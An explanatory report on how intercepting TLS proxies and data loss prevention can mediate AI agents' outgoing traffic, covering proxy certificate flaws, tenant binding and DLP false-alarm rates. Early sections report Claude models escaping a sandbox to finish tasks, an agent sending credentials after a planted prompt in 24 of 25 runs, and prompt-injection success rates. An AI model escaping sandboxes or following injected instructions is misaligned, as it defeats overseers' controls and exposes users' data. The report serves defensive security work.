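# What TLS interception and data loss prevention teach about mediating AI agent network traffic

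## How can a proxy read and check an AI agent's encrypted traffic?

An intercepting proxy is software or an appliance that sits between a computer and the internet, decrypts the traffic passing through it, checks the content, and encrypts it again before sending it on. Companies have used these proxies for years to find malware, enforce rules about which websites staff may use, and catch confidential data being sent out. Some AI agents now work behind similar proxies. An agent is a language model that uses tools to run code, read and write files, or send web requests, choosing each step based on the result of the last. An agent with access to both private files and the internet can send those files to the wrong place, and encryption hides the transfer from most of the equipment along the way.

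### How an agent leaks data

An agent can't do much without a network connection. A coding agent, for example, has to download the libraries a project depends on, read documentation on the web, and fetch bug reports. The same connection can also carry data out. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the Codex coding agent works on cloud tasks with internet access off by default. Customers can turn it on, limit it to chosen domains, and block the types of web request that normally send data rather than fetch it.

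Egress is network traffic that leaves the place where the agent runs. Exfiltration means moving data to someone who has no right to it.

A company's agent might compile quarterly sales figures and upload the finished spreadsheet to a cloud storage service. Thousands of other customers use the same service, each with its own separate account space, called a tenant. The spreadsheet belongs in the company's tenant. *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 engineering account from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts the risks by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

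A user can cause the leak through malice or carelessness. An employee who wants to work at home might tell the agent to put the spreadsheet in a personal account. Someone might also trick the employee. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to run a prompt that looked like routine work instructions but included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The model's safeguards depend largely on what the user seems to want, so they offered little protection when the instruction came from the user.

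The model can also go wrong without anyone manipulating it. It may misread the task and pick the wrong account. More capable models make fewer such mistakes, but Anthropic warns that they are better at finding ways around restrictions, and reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) to finish a task. If the upload to the company's tenant fails, a more capable agent might look for somewhere else to put the file.

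Outside attackers mostly rely on prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, one of the regional sales files could contain a line telling the agent to upload everything to an account the attacker owns. GitHub gives both surprising behavior and malicious instructions as reasons for the firewall around its Copilot coding agent.

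Better training reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Human approval isn't clearly a better safeguard. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission requests. Anthropic found that users paid less attention as the number of requests grew, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove that they had stopped reading, because most of the requests may well have been harmless.

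A check on the network is appealing because it does not depend on why the agent acted. A careless employee, a confused model or an attacker's hidden text can each lead to the same outgoing request, which sends a spreadsheet to the wrong account. A proxy can stop that request if it can read enough of it to tell that the account is wrong, but encryption makes that difficult.

### What TLS protects

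Web connections use TLS (Transport Layer Security), a protocol that encrypts the traffic and proves the server's identity. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), sets out what a connection should guarantee: the client (the program that opens the connection) knows which server it has reached, only the two endpoints can read the data, and nobody can alter the data on the way without detection. These guarantees should hold even against an attacker who controls the whole network between the endpoints, so ordinary network equipment cannot read the traffic.

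A connection begins with a handshake:

1. The client sends an opening message, the ClientHello, which lists the protocol versions and encryption methods it supports and usually contains its half of a key exchange.
2. The server picks from the list and replies with its own half. Each side combines the two halves into the same secret keys. An eavesdropper who recorded both messages cannot do so, and from here on the two sides encrypt everything.
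3. The server sends its certificate, a signed document that ties a domain name to a public key. It adds a signature over the whole handshake, which only the holder of the matching private key can produce.
4. Each side sends a short code that it has computed from the handshake and the shared keys. A matching code confirms that both hold the same keys and that nobody has tampered with the exchange.

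The certificate in step 3 is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it. Certificate authorities are organizations that check who controls a domain and then sign a certificate for it. Every device stores root certificates, which belong to the authorities it trusts to vouch for others. The client follows the chain of signatures from the server's certificate up to one of these roots and checks that the server's certificate names the domain the client requested. If either check fails, a secure client drops the connection.

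So when the sales agent connects to the storage service, TLS verifies that it has reached the real service, but not which of the service's customers will receive the spreadsheet. An upload to the attacker's tenant uses the same server and certificate as a legitimate upload, with equally strong encryption.

### Interception, step by step

An ordinary web proxy cannot read encrypted traffic. The client asks it to open a tunnel to a named server, and the proxy passes encrypted data between them. To read the data, the proxy has to be an endpoint of the encrypted connection. In TLS interception, the client's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which reads the content and opens a second encrypted connection to the server. Vendors often call this TLS inspection, and Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions for Transport Layer Security inspection* lists preventing exfiltration as one of its purposes.

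Certificates exist to prevent exactly this. The proxy does not hold the storage service's private key, so it cannot present the service's certificate as its own. The way round is for the proxy to act as a certificate authority. Administrators install the proxy's own root certificate on the device in advance, and from then on the device accepts any certificate that the proxy signs. The documentation for mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy, lays out the procedure in detail. For the spreadsheet upload it goes like this:

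1. The agent's upload program connects to the proxy and asks for a tunnel to the storage service.
2. The proxy replies that the tunnel is open, although it has not opened one.
3. The program starts a TLS handshake and states the service's domain name in its first message. The proxy puts this handshake on hold.
4. The proxy makes its own connection to the real storage service, completes a TLS handshake there, and receives the service's certificate.
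5. The proxy copies the domain names from that certificate into a new one, made on the spot, and signs it with its own authority.
6. The proxy resumes the first handshake and presents the new certificate. The program finds the right domain name and a chain that leads to a trusted root, so it carries on.
7. The program sends the upload. The proxy decrypts it and can now apply its rules. If the request passes, the proxy encrypts it again and sends it to the service over the second connection.

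The proxy pauses partway through because a single server can hold certificates for many domains. It cannot imitate the right one until it knows which domain the client wants and has seen the certificate the real server presents. Some networks skip steps 1 and 2 by redirecting the program's traffic to the proxy without any setting on the client, but the remaining steps are the same.

There are now two separate connections, but the program has evidence of only one. Rescorla requires an intercepting device to act as a proper TLS server to the client and a proper TLS client to the server, which includes verifying the real server's certificate. The standard's security analysis covers each connection separately but does not cover the two combined. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, a 2017 alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that the client can verify its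 connection to the proxy but must rely on the proxy for everything beyond it. A proxy that handles the server connection badly can leave the traffic less secure than it was without interception.

The root certificate also has to be installed where the agent runs. An agent often runs inside a container or virtual machine with its own trust store, so a certificate installed only on the employee's laptop has no effect there. For this reason, Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code documentation, tells customers who want inspection to install their proxy's certificate inside the sandbox.

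### What each checkpoint can read

Once decrypted, the upload is an ordinary web request. The path identifies the function or folder of the service being requested. A header normally carries the credential, a key or token that identifies the account making the request. The body holds the spreadsheet. All of this is encrypted in transit, so the decisions a checkpoint can make depend on how much of it the checkpoint can read.

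The simplest checkpoint is a packet filter, which reads little more than the server's IP address. It can block the agent from reaching whole machines or networks. But many domains share one address, so the filter may be unable to distinguish the storage service from an unrelated site on the same host.

A filter that reads domain names does better. It can enforce a domain allowlist, a list of the only domains the agent may contact. The filter can read the name without decrypting anything, because the client normally sends it in readable form in the ClientHello or in its request for a tunnel. This design is common for agents. Anthropic's May 2026 documentation for Claude Code describes a built-in proxy that filters by the requested name and does not decrypt TLS. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, describes the same limit in the network filter for its agent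 sandboxes. Both companies warn that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can allow exfiltration.

The client also chooses what name to state, and Anthropic cautions that code in the sandbox could exploit this to reach hosts that are not on the list. The name may become harder to read, because *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a March 2026 standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, defines an extension that encrypts it. They suggest that companies that depend on reading the name could disable the extension on the devices they manage, or intercept the connections.

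| What the request contains | Packet filter | Domain-name filter | Intercepting proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's network address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domain name | No | Yes, unless encrypted | Yes |
| Path | No | No | Yes |
| Account credential | No | No | Yes |
| Content of the file | No, only its approximate size | No, only its approximate size | Yes |
| **What it can decide about the upload** | Whether the agent may reach this server | Whether the agent may use this storage service | Whether this file may go to this account |

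Only the intercepting proxy can tell the right upload from the wrong one, because they differ in the credential. Both send the same spreadsheet to the same address and domain, and quite possibly to the same path. Anthropic has described a case in which files left through a domain on its allowlist and ended up in an attacker's account.

Companies that intercept traffic have mostly used that access to search its content. Data loss prevention (DLP) products scan outgoing material for sensitive data, such as card numbers or confidential documents, and block or report it. DLP could recognize the sales figures, but the company wants these figures to go to the storage service. A rule that considers only content must therefore either block the legitimate upload or allow the theft.

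The alternative is to check whose account the request would use. Tenant binding is the rule that a request may leave only if it acts on an approved tenant. The proxy can enforce it by rejecting any credential that the company did not issue. The service can also enforce it through tenant restriction, in which the proxy adds a header naming the approved accounts and the service refuses all others. In a third arrangement, called credential injection, the proxy adds the key to each request, so the agent never holds one.

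Even after decrypting a request, the proxy may not be able to tell who owns the key in it, because a key is often just a long random string. The proxy needs some other way to identify the owner. It also can't check requests that take another route, and an agent with several tools may have several ways out. Security engineers call it complete mediation when every outgoing request passes through the check.

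Tenant binding, which ties each outgoing request to an approved account, is still the most direct way to address the misdirected spreadsheet, because the right and wrong uploads differ only in which account receives them. Does it stop data from reaching an attacker's account on an allowed domain, and where does it fail?

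## Does intercepting TLS make connections less secure?

To check which account an upload will reach, a proxy has to decrypt it and then make its own encrypted connection to the storage service, so the upload is only as safe as that second connection. In tests between 2015 and 2018, most interception products secured that connection less well than an ordinary web browser would, and some were so weak that an attacker on the network could have read all the traffic. Most of the faults came from how vendors built and configured the products, so a better proxy could avoid them.

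### How a website can detect a proxy

The largest study, *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017), looked for signs of interception at the website's end by comparing the User-Agent header with the ClientHello. The User-Agent header gives the browser's name and version, and a proxy normally passes it on unchanged. The ClientHello is the message that opens a TLS connection, and a proxy sends its own, with its own choice of encryption methods and optional features. If the header names Chrome but the ClientHello offers a feature that Chrome has never had, something in between has replaced the connection.

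One such feature, the heartbeat extension, revealed most proxies. None of the four major browsers had ever supported it, yet 82% of the intercepted connections offered it. The researchers collected 874 browser handshakes and examined 104 products, and no product's handshake matched a browser's. They used the handshakes to write rules for checking whether a ClientHello could have come from a given browser.

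The rules can miss interception and can also report it where there is none. They miss proxies that copy the browser's settings exactly, so the most careful proxies are the hardest to find, and the sample may lean toward careless ones. They can also mistake automated programs that claim to be browsers for intercepted connections. At Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites, the researchers first classified 31% of connections as intercepted and blamed much of this on bots. They then removed the suspicious handshakes and kept only large US networks that mainly serve end users. This lowered the figure to 10.9%, which they warn may still be too high.

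### What the measurements found

The study covered 7.75 billion handshakes. Interception rates were 4.0% at the servers that Firefox browsers contact for updates, 6.2% at a group of popular shopping sites, and 10.9% at Cloudflare, compared with 0.2% and 0.4% in two earlier studies. Firefox keeps its own list of root certificates, so intercepting it takes an extra step, which probably explains the lower rate there. Nearly half of the Firefox cases matched the default settings of a TLS library for Android phones. Most of these were on mobile carriers' networks, and the researchers could not tell which app was responsible. The data from the shopping sites is more informative about interception by companies. Among the cases there in which the researchers could identify the product, 58% came from antivirus software and 35% from corporate proxies.

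To judge the effect on security, they graded each connection on a scale of their own, since no standard one existed:

- **A:** as good as a modern browser.
- **B:** not ideal, but not open to any known attack.
- **C:** open to a known attack, for example because it offers RC4, an encryption method with known weaknesses.
- **F:** severely broken, so that an attacker positioned on the network could intercept and decrypt the connection. A product that doesn't check certificates gets an F.

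They then compared the grade of the connection that arrived with the grade the browser would have earned by itself.

| Intercepted connections | Less secure, per the paper's introduction | Less secure, per its results | Severely broken | More secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 97% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites | 32% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, US | 54% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
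| Shopping sites, network appliances only | 62% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 0.9% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for connections that became less secure and doesn't explain the difference. The lower set is safer to use because it matches the paper's breakdown of how many connections moved from each grade to each other grade, and because Durumeric and colleagues used it in their conference slides.

The last row matters most for companies. It covers connections that passed through a middlebox, a network appliance that handles traffic for many computers. Of these connections, 58% were severely broken. The researchers also examined 25 heavily intercepted networks in the Firefox data, mostly financial firms, government agencies and educational institutions. Security had worsened in 24 of them.

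These grades describe exposure to attacks, and the study didn't count actual attacks. An attacker would still need a position between the proxy and the website. The grades also cover only the handshake. Browsers make further checks that none of the tested products made, such as consulting their makers' lists of revoked certificates, so even a product with an A probably lowered security somewhat. When the researchers couldn't identify a product, they had only its ClientHello, which doesn't show whether the product checks certificates, so some of the better grades may be too generous.

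The grading standard also changed during the study. Browser makers still considered RC4 safe when the shopping sites collected their data in August 2015, but had dropped it by the time of the Cloudflare measurements in May 2016. In the Cloudflare data, old browsers that offered RC4 therefore got a C, and a proxy that didn't offer it counted as an improvement.

### Tests in the laboratory

Field measurements show what products send but not how they handle a bad certificate, so Durumeric and colleagues installed twelve corporate appliances with their default settings and presented them with bad certificates. Eleven exposed connections to known attacks, and five of those received an F. The exception, from Blue Coat, copied the browser's list of encryption methods. Of twenty programs that run on the user's computer, such as antivirus software and parental controls, eighteen reduced security and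 ten received an F. Only three of the 32 products were as secure as a browser.

Blue Coat's good laboratory result is hard to reconcile with the field data. Its header was the most common sign of a corporate appliance at the shopping sites, where most appliance connections were severely broken. Older versions or altered settings might explain the difference, but this can't be determined from the study. Doing well in the laboratory evidently doesn't guarantee good connections once customers install the product.

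A year earlier, de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan, in *Killed by Proxy*, had looked more closely at software on the user's computer. They screened 55 antivirus and parental control products for Windows and found 14 that installed a root certificate, of which 12 intercepted traffic. They presented these with certificates that were wrong in nine ways, such as being expired, belonging to another domain, or having a signature that didn't match. They also tested for known attacks and looked at how each product stored its signing key, the private key that matches its root certificate.

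No product passed every test. Four let an attacker on the network impersonate any server as soon as the customer had installed the software, though for one of them this applied only to email. Two more allowed this once the customer turned on TLS filtering. Three products accepted nearly every bad certificate. A fourth compared the names in the certificate chain but never verified the signatures, so it would accept a forged chain with the right names. Nine of the twelve didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked.

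Appliances deserve a harder test because a single flawed one can expose hundreds or thousands of people. In *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (2018), Waked, Mannan and Youssef ran 32 certificate tests on 13 appliances, in 17 versions, between July 2017 and March 2018. Four appliances checked no certificates in their default configuration, and one of those still checked none after the testers turned checking on. The team's earlier conference paper, *To Intercept or Not to Intercept* (2018), covered six appliances and found two that checked no certificates.

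Other failures were common but less serious. Eleven appliances accepted certificates signed with MD5, an outdated algorithm that makes forgery possible. Exploiting this flaw takes more work than exploiting a proxy that accepts any certificate, and according to de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan, the authorities that browsers trust stopped issuing MD5 certificates in 2008. Eight appliances offered weak encryption methods, and only three checked for revoked certificates.

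### Why the products were weak

The most serious failures arise because only the proxy receives the server's real certificate. The client receives one that the proxy makes, which is always valid. If the sales agent's upload program connects through a proxy that doesn't check certificates, the program will receive a valid certificate even when the server is an impostor, so it can't detect the problem.

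Interception can also hide weak encryption from the browser. Waked and colleagues found that most appliances reported TLS 1.2, then the current version, to the browser even when the connection to the server used an older one. Browser makers have built many newer safeguards into the browser rather than into the TLS libraries that proxies use. The proxy therefore lacks these safeguards, and the browser can't apply them because it never sees the server's real certificate.

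Outdated components also weakened security. Durumeric and colleagues found products with TLS libraries years out of date, and others whose makers had introduced serious errors by modifying a library or writing their own. A proxy also needs a current list of trusted root certificates. One antivirus product in the *Killed by Proxy* tests used a list apparently dating from 2009. It still included DigiNotar, a certificate authority that the major browsers had stopped trusting in 2011 after a security breach.

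Fixes were slow to arrive. *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, Bursztein's summary of the 2017 study he co-wrote, points out that interception products lack the automatic updates that browsers have. The March 2015 version of Kaspersky's antivirus, for example, kept intercepting traffic after its 30-day trial ended, but then accepted every certificate. Kaspersky had fixed this by August, but the update didn't reach the customers who needed it, those with expired licenses.

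Vendors responded unevenly to the findings. Some vendors that Durumeric and colleagues contacted issued patches. Several others replied that secure configuration was the customer's job and did not change their defaults. When Waked and colleagues wrote to six companies after their 2017 tests, three answered, one with an automatic reply. Another, Netgate, said it opposed TLS interception on principle but included it because customers asked for it. Retests in 2018 found little improvement, and some products had new faults.

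#### One signing key on many machines

A proxy's signing key can be used to create a certificate for any website that will be accepted by any device that trusts the proxy's root certificate. If a vendor ships the same key with every copy of a product, anyone who obtains one copy can extract the key and use it to impersonate websites to all the other customers.

The best-known example is Superfish, a program that inserted advertisements into web pages and came preinstalled on some Lenovo laptops. It relied on a toolkit from Komodia, which created one root certificate per product instead of one per computer. An attacker who had that certificate's private key could pose as any website to anyone whose laptop ran Superfish. Researchers exposed this in February 2015, and that November two Dell laptop models turned out to have the same problem, with an identical root certificate and private key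 on every machine.

Makers of security appliances made the same mistake. Waked and colleagues installed each product more than once, compared the keys, and found that three products used the same key every time. McAfee had included a comment in the certificate recommending that customers replace it, but its setup process gave no warning. Cacheguard's documentation falsely stated that the appliance generated its certificate during installation.

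A unique key helps only if it stays secret. In the same tests, seven appliances stored their signing key where any user account on the appliance could read it, either unencrypted or protected by a password the testers could guess. Uninstalling a product doesn't always end the risk, because eight of the 14 products in *Killed by Proxy* left their root certificate behind, so the computer would continue to trust anything signed with the old key.

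### What interception can improve

Interception strengthened 4% of the intercepted connections at the shopping sites and 14% at Cloudflare. This happens when an old browser that supports only weak encryption connects through a proxy with a more modern TLS library. Bursztein cautions that these gains mostly reflect how the study ranked different weak encryption methods.

The main argument for interception is that it reveals what encrypted traffic contains. Attackers can hide malware inside TLS traffic, as *mdTLS* (2023) notes, and a filter that can't decrypt the traffic will miss it. Virus Bulletin's *Security products and HTTPS* (2017) argues that an organization may reasonably intercept its staff's traffic if the product does it well and people can still reach websites another way, such as on their own phones. It rejects interception by governments, because citizens have no such alternative.

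*A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, 2020) lists 19 situations in which someone still has a use for unencrypted traffic, including malware detection and compliance records. It leaves open whether these uses justify interception or whether interception is just the easiest way to continue old practices. The product tests can't settle this, because they measured how much interception weakened security, not how many attacks or leaks it stopped. A company that only wants to block certain websites may gain too little from interception to justify the risk, but the case is stronger for one that needs to know which account an upload will reach.

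### How to intercept more safely

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advises organizations to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of TLS interception before adopting it. If they decide they need it, they should verify that the product checks certificates properly and passes warnings on to the user. CISA recommends testing this with BadSSL, a public website with deliberately faulty certificates and weak settings. If a computer rejects one of the site's bad certificates over a direct connection, it should also reject the connection through the proxy.

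de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan offer more detailed advice to the people who build proxies. A proxy should check certificates at least as strictly as popular browsers do, create a separate root certificate for each installation, and keep the signing key in the operating system's protected storage. It should also stop giving the client a false picture of the connection. They propose a handshake that works as follows:

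1. The client sends its ClientHello, which gives the highest TLS version it supports, V<sub>c</sub>, and its set of encryption methods, C<sub>c</sub>.
2. The proxy, which supports versions up to V<sub>p</sub> and the methods C<sub>p</sub>, holds this message and contacts the server. It offers the lower of the two versions, min(V<sub>c</sub>, V<sub>p</sub>), and only the methods that both it and the client support, C<sub>c</sub> ∩ C<sub>p</sub>.
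3. The server, with its own V<sub>s</sub> and C<sub>s</sub>, chooses. The result is version min(V<sub>c</sub>, V<sub>p</sub>, V<sub>s</sub>) and one method from C<sub>c</sub> ∩ C<sub>p</sub> ∩ C<sub>s</sub>.
4. The proxy passes this choice back to the client and completes both handshakes with it.

Both connections then use the same TLS version and encryption method. If the server supports only an old version, the client finds out and can refuse to continue. But an outdated proxy limits every connection through it to the versions and encryption methods it supports.

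### What TLS 1.3 changed

All of these tests predate the wide use of TLS 1.3, which removed many of the weaknesses they found. TLS 1.3 allows only modern encryption methods, so a proxy that uses it to connect to the storage service can't use RC4 or the other broken methods behind many of the C and F grades. Broadcom's *Responsibly Intercepting TLS and the Impact of TLS 1.3*, a vendor paper, accepts that the intercepting appliance is responsible for supporting the protocol's latest security features.

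A proxy that supports both TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3 may still use TLS 1.2 with some servers. TLS 1.3 also can't force a proxy to check certificates, update its list of roots, or protect its signing key. The worst failures in the laboratory were of these kinds, and they remain possible.

TLS 1.3 also made it harder to read traffic without intercepting it. In one common older handshake, the client encrypted a secret with the server's long-term key. A device with a copy of this key could decrypt everything the server received, including recordings of past traffic. TLS 1.3 rules this out by using temporary keys for every connection. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot describe how the banking industry responded by promoting a rival standard, Enterprise TLS, that kept such monitoring possible.

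This part of the change hardly affects a company watching its agents' outgoing traffic, since the company never had the storage service's private key. However, TLS 1.3 also encrypts the server's certificate, which a filter could read under TLS 1.2 to confirm which site had answered.

Interception products in turn affected TLS 1.3. According to Bursztein, middleboxes contributed to its delayed release in browsers. Some mishandled any version number they didn't recognize, so a TLS 1.3 ClientHello still gives its version as 1.2 in the original field and lists the real one in an extension.

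*Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (October 2026) still cites the interception rates from 2015 and 2016, a range of 4 to 10%, when explaining the design of its own intercepting proxy. Those figures are about ten years old and can't show how common interception is today or how well current gateways do it.

### What carries over to an agent's proxy

None of these studies tested an AI agent, but an agent behind an intercepting proxy also relies on the proxy to check the server's certificate. Suppose the proxy confirms that the sales agent's upload uses the company's account but fails to notice that an impostor has answered in place of the storage service. The impostor then receives the spreadsheet and, even under credential injection, the credential. Tying requests to approved accounts therefore works only if the proxy also checks certificates properly.

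If a proxy accepts a bad certificate, an agent's tools are also less likely than a browser to catch it. In the appliance tests, Firefox sometimes rejected a certificate that the proxy had accepted. Agents often send requests with scripts and command-line tools, and Waked and colleagues warn that such software may be less up to date than a browser. But if an agent's tools check certificates poorly, a well-built proxy could make their connections safer, as some proxies did for old browsers.

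Several of the tested products responded to a bad certificate by asking the user whether to continue. An agent's proxy should refuse the connection instead, because there may be no one watching, and if the agent can answer the question itself, a prompt injection could make it say yes.

Strict TLS settings are easier to use on an agent's proxy than on a corporate one. Employees visit many sites, including badly maintained ones, and strict settings block some of them. An appliance in the 2018 tests that accepted only TLS 1.2 cut its users off from part of the web. An agent with a short domain allowlist may need only a few well-run services, in which case its proxy can require modern encryption and valid certificates with little disruption.

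The signing key needs more protection with an agent than in an office, because the agent may run an attacker's code. If the key is stored inside the agent's sandbox, a hijacked agent could read it, just as ordinary programs could read the keys of several of the antivirus products. The sandbox needs only the root certificate, which isn't secret, so the key can stay outside with the proxy. Companies also tend to create many sandboxes from a single template. As with Superfish, a key included in the template would end up in every copy.

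CISA's test also works for agents, as long as the company runs it inside the sandbox with the tools the agent uses. The company should repeat the test after every update to the proxy. In 2018, a newer version of Cisco's appliance accepted expired intermediate certificates, which link a server's certificate to a trusted root, although the previous version had blocked them.

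## How much escaping data does data loss prevention catch?

Data loss prevention (DLP) products, which search decrypted requests for sensitive data, are most useful against accidents, because someone who attaches the wrong file has usually done nothing to disguise it. They are much less effective when the sender changes the data's form first, which an AI agent can do in seconds. Even an accurate product will raise far more false alarms than true ones if nearly all traffic is harmless.

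### How DLP recognizes sensitive data

#### Patterns and checksums

A pattern rule describes what a type of data looks like, such as the 16 digits of a payment card. Order numbers and tracking codes can look the same, so products add other tests. Card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and only about one in ten random numbers passes this test. US Social Security numbers have no check digit. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) gives the format the government uses for them, and about 89% of all nine-digit numbers fit it.

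Products therefore also look for a keyword such as "SSN" near the number, though how near is a matter of judgment. For example, Practical 365's *New Interface and New Capabilities Make It Easier to Manage Sensitive Information* cut the search window for a password rule from 300 characters to 80 because the wider window was expected to cause many false alarms.

Patterns can catch a card number that the company has never seen, if it is in a standard format. They miss numbers that someone has written in words, broken up, encoded or put in a picture. They also miss data that has no distinctive format. The sales agent's spreadsheet would probably pass, because revenue figures look like any other numbers.

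#### Exact matching

For exact matching, the company supplies a table of real records, such as its customer database. The product turns each value into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input and is hard to reverse. It then hashes the values in outgoing traffic and looks for matches. Cloudflare's *DLP Exact Data Match beta now available* describes a version in which the customer's browser hashes the table, so Cloudflare never receives the original data.

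A match on one field can easily be a coincidence, since many people share a name. Trellix's *Exact data matching* recommends requiring two or more fields from the same record, such as a name and a Social Security number. False alarms should then be rare, but the method detects only values in the table. Changing one character of a value completely changes its hash. A product can allow for variations it expects, such as missing hyphens, but it can't detect a total or an average that the agent calculated from the records.

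#### Document fingerprints

Fingerprinting extends the idea to running text. The product splits a confidential document into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and stores a hash of each. It hashes outgoing text the same way and counts the matches. With five-word shingles, a 1,000-word document produces 996 hashes. Changing one word in the middle alters only five of them, so a lightly edited copy still matches, and so does a page pasted from the original.

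A paraphrase that leaves no five-word run intact produces no match. *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments*, a 2022 survey of DLP methods, lists missed leaks of modified data as a weakness of shingles. Microsoft's document fingerprinting doesn't detect sensitive information in password-protected files, files that contain only images, or files over 4 MB, according to its *Implement document fingerprinting*. Saving a document in a newer format can also prevent a perfect match, so Microsoft offers partial matching as well. Partial matching finds more altered copies but needs tuning to limit false alarms.

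#### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on examples of contracts or medical records can recognize one that nobody has registered. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports 95.0% accuracy at sorting documents into security categories with a model that runs on an ordinary computer.

Classifiers respond to meaning as well as wording, so a paraphrase is less likely to get past them. They can still fail on material unlike their training examples. According to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026), rewording easily defeats rule-based detectors, while detectors that look at meaning raise more false alarms.

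All four methods fail if the sender encrypts a file before uploading it. The proxy can remove the TLS encryption around the request, but it has no key for the file inside.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents make a million requests a day, ten of which are real leaks. Its DLP product detects 99% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless requests. Each day it produces:

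- **True alarms:** 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- **False alarms:** 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- **Share of alarms that are true:** 9.9 ÷ 5,010 ≈ 0.2%, or about one in 500

*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) calls this combination of a low false alarm rate and mostly false alarms the base-rate fallacy. It arises because harmless events far outnumber attacks. Better detection hardly helps, because a product that caught every leak would find only one more leak every ten days. Half of the alarms would be true only if the false alarm rate fell to about 0.001%, or one in 100,000 harmless requests.

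If the product blocks everything it flags, it stops about 5,000 legitimate requests a day. This is especially a problem for agents because a single task can take hundreds of requests. If false alarms occur at random, a task with 200 requests has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. They would probably cluster instead, so that some tasks failed every time and others never did. Microsoft warns that false alarms obstruct work and make users trust the product less.

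If the product only sends alerts, work continues, but any leaked data has already gone by the time someone reads the alert. Reading 5,000 alerts a day at five minutes each would take about 52 people working eight-hour shifts.

Checking fewer requests reduces false alarms. If only 10,000 of the million requests are uploads and all ten leaks are among them, checking just the uploads gives about 50 false alarms, and one alarm in six is a real leak. However, a request that fetches a page can also carry data in its web address, so checking only uploads misses some leaks.

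Test results can understate the share of alarms that would be false in real use, because test sets contain so many leaks. In *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026), a language model checked prompts for sensitive content before they reached a coding agent. It blocked 96.5% of the sensitive prompts or held them for review, and wrongly stopped 3.0% of the harmless ones. Of the 927 test prompts, 368 were sensitive, so about 95% of its alarms were correct. If it checked a million requests a day with the same error rates, and only ten contained leaks, it would raise about 30,000 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in roughly 3,100 would be correct.

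Half of the language model's checks took more than 0.67 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 2.4 seconds. The catch rate also depended on the model. With the same written policy, three other models caught between 64.1% and 89.7% of the sensitive prompts.

### What independent tests found

The best independent figures come from documents and tables rather than network traffic. Larson and Leach gave four detectors the text of 1,773 scanned documents in which people had already marked the personal data. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) used 66 tables with 2,061 columns and labeled by hand whether each column was really sensitive.

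| What the detector looked for | Detector | Share of sensitive items found | Share of flagged items that were sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security numbers in scanned documents | Presidio | 97% | Not reported |
| | Google DLP | 93% | Not reported |
| | Amazon Comprehend | 77% | Not reported |
| | Microsoft Azure | 70% | Not reported |
| Sensitive columns in tables | Google DLP | 63% | 53% |
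| | Presidio | 62% | 52% |
| | Qwen3 14B, a language model | 94% | 73% |

Google DLP and Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, did well on Social Security numbers but poorly on the tables. One reason is that both tools treat any match as sensitive, which is nearly always right for a Social Security number but may be wrong for an address, since it could belong to a public office. Telkamp and Hulsebos had the language model first identify the type of data and then judge its sensitivity in the context of the whole table, which removed many false alarms.

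Larson and Leach recorded eleven types of personal data, but seven of them, including place of birth and health status, were not supported by any of the four detectors. Most of the Social Security numbers that the detectors missed had no keyword nearby. Some had their label in a column heading far above, and others had no label. The documents were old scans from the tobacco industry, so results might differ for modern files.

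None of these tests ran a complete DLP product on live traffic with a known number of leaks, so they don't show what share of escaping data a product would catch. Independent evidence is scarce, and vendor figures are used instead. For example, *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* cites data from Cyberhaven, a data security company, which classified 34.8% of what workers submit to AI tools as sensitive. That figure depends on how accurately Cyberhaven classifies data. The claim that exact matching reduces false alarms also comes from companies that sell it, though the claim is plausible given how the method works.

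*Data Leakage Prevention* (Hauer, 2014) concluded that the products of the time, as sold, could not reliably protect information and could only make some incidents less likely. They are still useful against accidental leaks. When an employee sends a customer list to the wrong address, the names and numbers are in their usual form, and the product needs to recognize only a few of them to stop the whole file. If a detector finds 70% of Social Security numbers and its misses are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one in a list of five. Real misses are less independent, because a layout that hides one number from the detector probably hides the others in the same column.

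### Flaws in the products themselves

A DLP product handles a lot of confidential data and often runs with high privileges, so its own security matters. In 2007, researchers from the security firm Matasano found flaws in several vendors' products. According to Dark Reading's *Black Hat*, the flaws would let an attacker evade the products, alter their records of stolen data, or even use them to infect computers.

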